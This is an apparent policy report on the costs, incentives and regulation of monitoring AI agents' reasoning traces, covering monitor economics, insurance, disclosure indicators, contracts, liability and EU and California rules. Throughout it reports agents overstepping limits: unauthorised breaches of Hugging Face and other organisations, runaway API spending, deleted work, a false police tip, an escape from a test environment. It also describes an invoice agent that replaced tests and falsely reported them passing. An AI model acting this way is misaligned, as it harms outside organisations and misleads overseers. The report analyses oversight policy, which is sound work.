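An alarm prevents loss only if someone responds before the damage is done, so the share of loss prevented is not the same as recall. On June 27, about two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents communicating through an improvised message board, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had seen an agent using the message board in late May. Leaders handling a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant it was.

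Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad sessions, staff act on half of the alarms, and half of the damage is still preventable when they do. Monitoring then prevents only 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 24%, of the loss, which raises the half-cent monitor's threshold from $62.50 to about $210. Improving recall to 100% would increase the share prevented only to 25%. Better procedures for responding to alarms could double or triple the benefit at little extra computing cost.

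OpenAI has since changed its procedure. When a critical security boundary has likely been violated, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This should prevent more of the loss, but a false alarm that leads to a pause wastes more than five minutes of a reviewer's time.

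### What incidents have cost

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. A financial company's agent found a corrupted ledger entry and kept trying to correct it. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid API calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. A monitor that costs 20 cents per session and prevents 80% of a $50,000 loss breaks even if such an incident happens once in 200,000 sessions. If the monitor costs half a cent per session, it breaks even at one incident in 8 million sessions.

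But a spending limit would have stopped that agent at almost no cost. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server erased months of work. Backups might have limited the damage. A company calculating the benefit of reading traces should count only the losses that cheaper precautions would not prevent.

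Data breaches can cost much more. The average breach costs a record $5 million, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). If an agent's misbehaviour led to a breach of that size, one incident per 20 million sessions would justify a 20-cent monitor, and one per 800 million would justify a half-cent monitor. But the average is for data breaches in general, and AI agents may cause smaller or larger ones.

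OpenAI's investigation of its own agents shows how expensive it can be to look for misbehaviour after the fact. The company was spending over $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records, according to *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026). *旗下智能体频繁闯祸，OpenAI每天要烧掉超50万美元来调查* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that it used AI to help screen the data and planned to add more computing power. The same daily budget would pay for 100 million checks at half a cent each. Some of that search might have been necessary even with monitoring, since a monitor would not have caught everything and investigators would still have needed to trace the damage.

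The frequency of incidents is harder to establish than their cost. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but a count doesn't give a rate. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a survey in which most firms said an agent had affected their business or customers. Suppose exactly half had at least one incident in a year. That would mean about one bad session in 1,400 if each firm ran 1,000 sessions, or about one in 144,000 if each ran 100,000. The threshold for a 20-cent monitor would be about $360 in the first case and $36,000 in the second.

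### Why a company might decline a monitor that pays

A deployer that considers only its own finances will compare the monitor's cost with its own share of the loss. Suppose a bad session causes $10,000 of damage, of which $2,000 falls on the deployer and the rest on its customers. If one session in 10,000 is bad and monitoring prevents 80% of the damage, it avoids 80 cents of expected damage per session but saves the deployer only 16 cents. The deployer would therefore turn down a monitor that costs 20 cents per session, even though the total benefit is four times the cost.

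Providers face the same problem. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems and an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. By October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). They included Australian government bodies, whose officials learned of the breaches almost three months later, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). Those organisations had to deal with incidents they could not have prevented by monitoring OpenAI's traces.

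OpenAI bore some of the damage itself, since it paused research, rebuilt systems and paid for investigations. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) argued that OpenAI's handling of the incident could affect its share price when it goes public. OpenAI then put significantly more computing power into trace monitoring, so a sufficiently public incident can lead a company to monitor more. A smaller deployer whose agent sends out wrong invoices without attracting publicity may never face that pressure.

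Rare losses are also easy to ignore. Suppose one session in 10,000 is bad, and one bad session in 1,000 causes a $2.5 million loss while the rest cause none. The average loss per bad session is $2,500, just enough to cover a 20-cent monitor. But a $2.5 million loss occurs only once in 10 million sessions, so a company that runs 100,000 sessions a year would expect to wait a century for one. In its own records, monitoring would almost certainly look like a waste of money.

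Competition makes this worse, because a company that pays for monitoring every month competes with rivals that skip it and face higher costs only if an incident occurs. The Next Web reported that Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety group Fathom, thought OpenAI's slowdown was sincere but that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure.

### Can insurers put a price on it?

Insurance could turn a rare, unpredictable loss into a regular premium. If insurers charged less for monitored agents, a deployer could compare the discount with the monitor's cost and wouldn't have to estimate the odds of a loss itself. But insurers would have trouble setting the discount. Claims Journal reports that losses caused by AI agents are hard to price because there is little claims history and nobody yet fully understands what the agents can do.

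Insurance would weaken the incentive to monitor if the premium didn't depend on monitoring. If such a policy covered 80% of each loss, preventing one would save the deployer only the other 20%. A bad session would then have to cause an average of $12,500 in damage, instead of $2,500, for the 20-cent monitor to pay for itself.

Exclusions give a deployer more reason to pay for monitoring, since they leave it with the whole loss. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions for AI are spreading in general liability and professional policies. Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies evidence to insurers, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were writing AI out of policies faster than they were writing it in. But a deployer that doesn't know it has lost its cover won't buy a monitor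 to replace it. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their existing policies instead of excluding AI, and those policies usually cover only losses from a security event, such as unauthorised access. But an agent can do damage with access its deployer gave it. The invoice agent had permission to edit the test file, so a cyber policy might not cover the resulting losses. Some insurers sell specialist cover for AI that performs badly or produces false information, which might suit this case better.

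The start-up Harbor plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would have a reason to miss as few harmful actions as possible, because it would pay for the damage they cause. But it can't read the raw traces of agents built on closed models.

### Who can monitor most cheaply?

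The provider can monitor reasoning traces at no net cost because it already holds the trace and the internal states, pays for chips rather than list prices for model use, and can spread engineering costs over many customers. OpenAI's layered system, for example, runs activation classifiers on every token before anything reaches an automated investigator.

Even so, OpenAI's 20% overhead is far higher than the 1% of the example cascade. The classifiers cost very little, so the investigations presumably account for most of the overhead. On the 45.6-cent request, a 20% overhead is about 9 cents. If 2% of requests reached an investigator, each investigation would cost about $4.50, ten times as much as the request. OpenAI's figure comes from tool-using research work and varies widely between workloads, so ordinary customer traffic might cost much less to monitor.

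The deployer, though, knows the task and how serious a mistake would be. A provider reading the invoice agent's trace might not know whether the programmer had allowed the agent to replace tests. The deployer could also compare the agent's claims with real invoices, a check that doesn't depend on the trace.

The deployer and the provider could divide the work. The deployer would describe the forbidden actions and identify the tools that can do serious damage. The provider would apply those rules to the raw trace and return any warnings without revealing the trace. This would avoid the cost of two full monitors and protect the provider's trade secrets reasonably well. But the deployer would have to trust the provider to report its own product's failures, and a provider may be reluctant to tell a customer that its agent lied.

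### How to charge for it

**Including the cost of monitoring in the token price** gives the best coverage because customers can't opt out. If computing takes 30% of revenue, monitoring that adds 20% to computing costs would require a 6% price increase. If computing takes two-thirds of revenue, as Epoch AI estimates, the increase would be about 13%. Customers with harmless tasks would subsidise those with dangerous ones, and a rival without monitoring could undercut the provider by the same percentage.

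Flat subscriptions are harder to adjust. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) reports this estimate for a customer who uses the subscription to its limit on long agent tasks. Monitoring that adds 20% to that cost would add as much as $2,800, 14 times what the customer pays. The heaviest users of agents would be the most expensive to monitor and would leave the provider the least money to pay for it.

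**A separate fee** lets customers decide what protection is worth to them. Companies already spend heavily on other kinds of monitoring. Dubie (2026) reported in *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability* on a survey of 2,050 technology workers by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. In it, 57% said their organisations spent more on observing their systems than on the systems themselves. Most of that spending keeps systems running, so buyers might not pay as much to detect deception, even though an Astra check that adds 25% looks modest by comparison. In the same survey, 60% said unexpected jumps in their bills caused more strain than consistently high costs, so a fixed fee per session might sell better than a charge for every token of reasoning. Customers would still have little reason to pay either charge if others bore most of the losses.

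**Checking only high-stakes actions** can make a money-losing monitor save more than it costs. Suppose a million sessions include 100 bad ones that cost an average of $1,000. A monitor that costs 20 cents per session and prevents 80% of losses would cost $200,000 to run on every session and prevent $80,000 of losses. If 5% of the sessions account for 90% of the losses, monitoring only those would cost $10,000 and prevent $72,000.

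This depends on predicting which work is dangerous. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and internal deployments, which it considered the riskiest work, but the breach happened during cybersecurity evaluations. Even a crude, cheap monitor on everything else gives some protection if the prediction is wrong.

Some large OpenAI customers can now pay only when the AI completes its task, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. This moves part of the cost of failure to the provider, which can prevent some failures by reading traces. But if the agent's own report decides whether the task is complete, the provider earns more from an agent that fakes success. The invoice agent said all 40 tests had passed, so under this arrangement its customer would have paid in full. The arrangement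 rewards honest monitoring only if the customer or an independent check decides what counts as success.

### Conditions that have to hold together

For monitoring to pay for itself without outside help, both the technology and the incentives have to work.

| Condition | Has anyone demonstrated it? |
|---|---|
| The trace contains evidence of misbehaviour | Yes in several tests, but newer models are getting harder to monitor |
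| A cheap monitor catches most deception | Partly; low cost is clear, but recall on real traffic isn't |
| False alarms are rare enough to review | OpenAI achieved a low alert rate on internal traffic, with unknown recall |
| Staff act before the damage is done | Not reliably |
| Whoever pays for monitoring can have the trace read | Yes for providers and users of open models, but not for most deployers of closed models |
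| The monitor saves the computing it uses | No; Cui and colleagues saved tokens with a separate efficiency monitor |
| The payer bears enough of the loss | Sometimes, mainly when an agent damages its own operator |
| Insurers reward monitoring accurately | No; they have too little claims history |
| Rivals can't gain much by skipping it | No |

A provider monitoring its own internal agents comes closest to meeting these conditions. A deployer that pays to use a closed model is furthest from meeting them, because it may bear the loss but cannot check the raw reasoning traces.

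## Could disclosure, contracts or regulation offset the pressure?

Disclosure, contracts and regulation could each offset some of the commercial pressure to skip monitoring, but the main laws and proposals don't require a company to read any particular share of its reasoning traces. Most of them deal with keeping traces readable rather than monitoring them. The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring monitoring. Its signatories have to consider monitoring hidden reasoning, but the code doesn't set a minimum amount or bind deployers.

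### Why a company hesitates to pay alone

Suppose monitoring costs each of two rival providers $6 million a year, and a provider that monitors alone also loses $4 million in profit to its cheaper rival. If both monitor, each gains $15 million from fewer scandals and greater trust in AI agents. If only one does, each gains $3 million. Compared with a market in which neither monitors, one provider's position is:

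| | Rival monitors | Rival doesn't monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Provider monitors | +$9 million | −$7 million |
| Provider doesn't monitor | +$7 million | 0 |

A provider does better by monitoring if it trusts its rival to monitor too, and by skipping the expense if it doesn't. Without that trust, both can end up with nothing, although both would prefer the $9 million. Reliable information about the rival's monitoring could solve this problem.

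But if monitoring by both were worth only $10 million to each, the $9 million would shrink to $4 million, and a provider would skip monitoring even if it knew its rival was paying for monitoring. Information alone wouldn't help, so customers, courts or a regulator would have to make skipping at least $3 million less attractive. These figures are invented, and it isn't clear which case is closer to the real industry.

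Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a similar problem in the design of models. Models that don't reason in human language might perform as well at lower cost. Everyone might benefit if developers kept to designs that people can monitor, but each developer may fear that a rival will switch. The paper is concerned with the extra cost of a monitorable design, called the monitorability tax, which is separate from the cost of reading traces. A company could accept the extra cost of a monitorable design and still not read the traces.

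### Publishing how readable the traces are

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators in the system cards they already release. An earlier version (Davies and Guest, July 2026) listed four indicators and asked separately for outside access to traces. The November update makes access an indicator too, and expands it to include details of the model's architecture. Davies and Bearman also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026.

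| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Audit result, all three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and basic design details, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | Average legibility of traces, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests of whether traces reflect the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor | Partial |
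| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the trace than with actions alone | Full |

Davies and Bearman conclude that companies could feasibly report on all five indicators, since at least one company has reported on each. The audit supports this only weakly, because for four of the five, no company made a full disclosure. A "partial" mark can mean that a company tested only one kind of task, or published the result in a research paper instead of a system card.

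The researchers chose the indicators from 21 candidates, scoring each from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how informative it was and whether outsiders could verify it. Outside access to traces scored highest, with 22 points out of 25. Training pressure on the trace got full marks for informativeness but only 12 points overall, because outsiders can't verify it and companies regard their training methods as highly sensitive. The final set therefore omits training pressure, the best-documented cause of misleading traces, which Baker and colleagues demonstrated.

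Davies and Bearman deliberately don't say which tests developers should run. This leaves room for better methods and makes it harder to train a model to pass a known test. But it lets each company choose a test that makes its models look good, and the three companies already measure the same properties in ways that outsiders can't easily compare. A provider needs at least one test in common with its rivals to know whether they are making sacrifices to keep traces readable.

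Disclosure should take little extra work for companies that already publish system cards. A bigger concern is that it may not change what companies do. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors, drew a lot of criticism and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman concede that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

Of the five proposed indicators, the one for detection comes closest to addressing cost. It calls for developers to describe any important differences between the monitor they tested and the one they use. Otherwise a company could publish the recall of a frontier monitor and run a much cheaper one on its customers' traffic. But the proposal leaves out coverage, the share of traces that are monitored, so a company could do well on all five indicators while reading 1% of its traces.

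### Publishing how many traces get read

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, covers only agents that AI companies use themselves. It recommends that companies publish the fraction of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. They would also report how many synthetic attacks (records of invented misbehaviour, made to test the monitor) reach a human reviewer, how many of those the reviewer escalates, and how long detection takes. The test results mean little unless the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

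With these figures, an outsider could estimate how much misbehaviour the whole system catches. Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' outputs, 80% of synthetic attacks reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 90% of those. If misbehaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored work, the company catches about 65% of it (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). If it monitors only 20% of outputs, it catches about 14%. A company that left out the share of outputs it monitors could report 72% in both cases.

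Outsiders can't do this calculation from current reports. According to GovAI, Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard flagged records, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many reach a person. OpenAI compares its monitoring with employees' own reports, but outsiders can learn little from this because those reports may cover only obvious cases. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

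A company that keeps records of its monitoring should be able to easily calculate what share of its traffic it monitors, and OpenAI has published a figure of 99.9% for its internal coding traffic. Reporting by deployment type is important because an average could hide a whole category of unmonitored agents. However, a public list of unmonitored deployments would help an attacker, and perhaps a misbehaving model. To limit this risk, companies could give exact figures to a regulator and publish only ranges.

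Coverage is also easy to inflate, because a company can reach 100% at almost no cost by searching every trace for the word "hack". The figure is informative only when reported with the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate.

### Agreements between competitors

The Frontier Model Forum, which warned that commercial pressure could eliminate this way of monitoring a model's reasoning, recommends four industry norms: developers should publish monitorability evaluations, avoid training traces to "look nice", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. Under the last norm, a developer might reject a change that made its model slightly more capable but its traces much less legible.

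This is a real commercial sacrifice, and a notable one for an industry body to suggest. But the Forum qualifies the norms on training and architecture with "all else equal" and says other considerations may override its recommendations. It also doesn't ask companies to monitor any share of their traffic, so a developer could follow all four norms without reading any of its customers' traces.

Delaney and colleagues consider three ways to make cooperation hold: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. The choice depends on the size of the monitorability tax relative to the benefit to society. If a model with unreadable reasoning cost 5% less to run, a voluntary agreement might survive. If it cost half as much, one company that broke the agreement could undercut the rest, and only a law would be likely to stop it. If that company were abroad, a domestic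 law might just move the business there.

Any of these agreements would need verification. Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly report externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. The suggested measure is "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can perform without interpretable intermediate steps such as written reasoning. A company could disclose this number without publishing the whole design. An inspector would still need other evidence to establish whether the company reads the model's written reasoning, because the measure covers only how much hidden reasoning is possible.

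Delaney and colleagues recommend that, whatever the size of the tax, developers publish evaluations, governments prepare to verify compliance, and outside researchers look for ways to monitor new architectures in case efforts to preserve current ones fail.

### Putting monitoring in the contract

Customers could also pay for monitoring through their contracts. A provider might promise to check a stated share of a customer's sessions with a monitor whose recall is known, and to send warnings within a set time. In the earlier example, monitoring cost 20 cents per session and prevented 80 cents of expected damage, but only 16 cents of that saving went to the deployer. The deployer's customers would avoid the other 64 cents, so they could cover the deployer's 4-cent shortfall and still come out 60 cents ahead per session.

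The customer can't see the raw traces, so it would struggle to check that the provider keeps its promise. An independent auditor could check instead. METR has already examined several companies' raw traces under agreed terms. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind has said it may give outsiders access to raw traces when a specific safety question justifies it. Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share architectural information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, though it warned that such information could easily leak.

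A government or a large bank might have enough bargaining power to get an audited contract, but a small firm that buys tokens online usually has to accept the provider's standard terms. And a contract protects only the people who sign it, so it does little for outsiders if someone else's agent breaks into their systems.

### Holding companies responsible

Courts could make companies pay for harm to outsiders. In *Suspicious Minds*, a November article in Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that more capable AI must not come at the expense of AI that people can scrutinise. They point to incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and attacked the software service RubyGems. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of a testing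 environment and hacked multiple companies.

Reasoning traces could matter a great deal in a legal dispute over such an incident. The record of actions shows that an agent sent the police a false tip, but the trace might show whether the agent had misread evidence or made the story up. A trace could also help establish whether the company had a warning in its records and failed to act on it. If companies were more likely to lose in court when they couldn't explain their agents' behaviour, monitoring would become more valuable to them.

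Liability could also discourage monitoring, because a stored trace that contains a plan to deceive is evidence against the company. Its lawyers might prefer to delete traces quickly or choose a model that writes shorter ones. To encourage monitoring, the law would have to treat a missing record at least as severely as an incriminating one.

### What current rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a *Safety & Security Chapter* for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting wrote in a statement accompanying the chapter that they expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Signing is voluntary, but providers can use the code to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, according to the encyclopedia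 article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists August 2, 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing the rules, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

Several of the code's measures affect reasoning traces:

- **Monitoring after release.** Signatories must monitor their models once they are on the market and take into account a list of example methods. One example is monitoring "hidden chains-of-thought" in models that the public can't download. A signatory that uses its own model in a product must include that product in its monitoring.
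- **Outside access.** Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the chains of thought if available. They can skip this for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.
- **Reporting.** Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office about developments that materially change the risks. The code's examples include a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans.
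- **Resources.** Management must oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money and computing power to the people responsible for managing risk.

Signatories must monitor their models but don't have to monitor reasoning traces. They have to consider the listed methods, and could then decide that another method suits their model better. The monitoring is also meant to assess whether large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, remain acceptable. A sample of traces might be enough for that, and one agent's faked invoice test would hardly affect the assessment.

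The reporting duty is more definite. In 2025, researchers asked developers to report on monitorability. As Constantin observed during the Astra dispute, the code turns that request into a required filing with the AI Office. The public may learn much less, because signatories only have to publish a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The chapter applies to providers of models, not deployers, so a company that builds an invoicing product on OpenAI's model has no duties under it. Other parts of the AI Act do regulate some organisations that use AI for high-risk purposes.

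The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). According to the Legislature's analysis, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. BillTrack50 puts the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in annual revenue and the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident at 15 days.

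None of these duties sets a minimum for reading traces. But because a large developer must follow its published framework, a promise there to monitor its agents' reasoning becomes a legal obligation. Outsiders can then enforce that promise, so a cautious developer has a reason to promise less. The law covers frontier developers but not businesses that only rent their models.

New York's RAISE Act has a similar limit. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written while California was still debating its bill, describes both measures as applying only to large frontier developers.

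### Objections to a stronger rule

A stronger rule might require large providers to monitor a minimum share of agent sessions and publish the results. Monitoring 100 million sessions would cost $500,000 at half a cent each. With a frontier monitor at 20 cents each, it would cost $20 million, so requiring one everywhere would be hard to justify. Fixed costs are a bigger problem for small companies, which is a good reason to begin with the largest providers. A $1 million compliance programme would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold, but 10% for a company with $10 million in revenue. The EU code similarly lets smaller companies report in less detail.

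Publishing the percentage of traces monitored raises little privacy concern, because the figure reveals nothing about any one user. A required minimum raises more, because it could force a provider to read the traces of customers who had paid for zero retention. For those customers, the rule could accept a check made before the provider deletes the trace, though this costs more. Outside evaluators pose less of a privacy problem because they can examine traces from their own test tasks instead of customers' conversations.

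Companies have better grounds for protecting raw traces and architectures, which could help rivals build competing models. Davies and Bearman would therefore let only government bodies, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders see them, and the EU treats the information it receives as confidential. Either arrangement could still leak some information. But knowing that OpenAI monitors 40% or 90% of a certain kind of traffic would not help a rival train a model, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold coverage figures.

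The most serious objection is that a rule could keep requiring a method after it stops working. If the decline that Taylor and colleagues reported continues, a law that specifically required companies to read traces might make them pay to process text that no longer revealed anything. It might also discourage companies from using a cheaper architecture, even if researchers had found an equally good way to monitor it. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to prefer written reasoning only until other methods offer similar insight. It also acknowledges that training a model's reasoning directly might sometimes improve safety overall, even if it makes the trace less useful for monitoring.

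Uplift could show when traces have stopped being useful. If a monitor does no better with the trace than without it, a company gains little by reading the trace, and Davies and Bearman say developers should then reconsider how much effort to put into preserving it. But using low uplift as a legal test would create a loophole, because a company could escape the duty by letting its traces deteriorate. A safer rule would let a provider replace trace monitoring only with a method that catches at least as much misbehaviour on the same tests. The European Commission's code already recognises equally safe and more efficient alternatives. If no available method met that standard, the regulator would have to decide whether the provider could keep selling the model.
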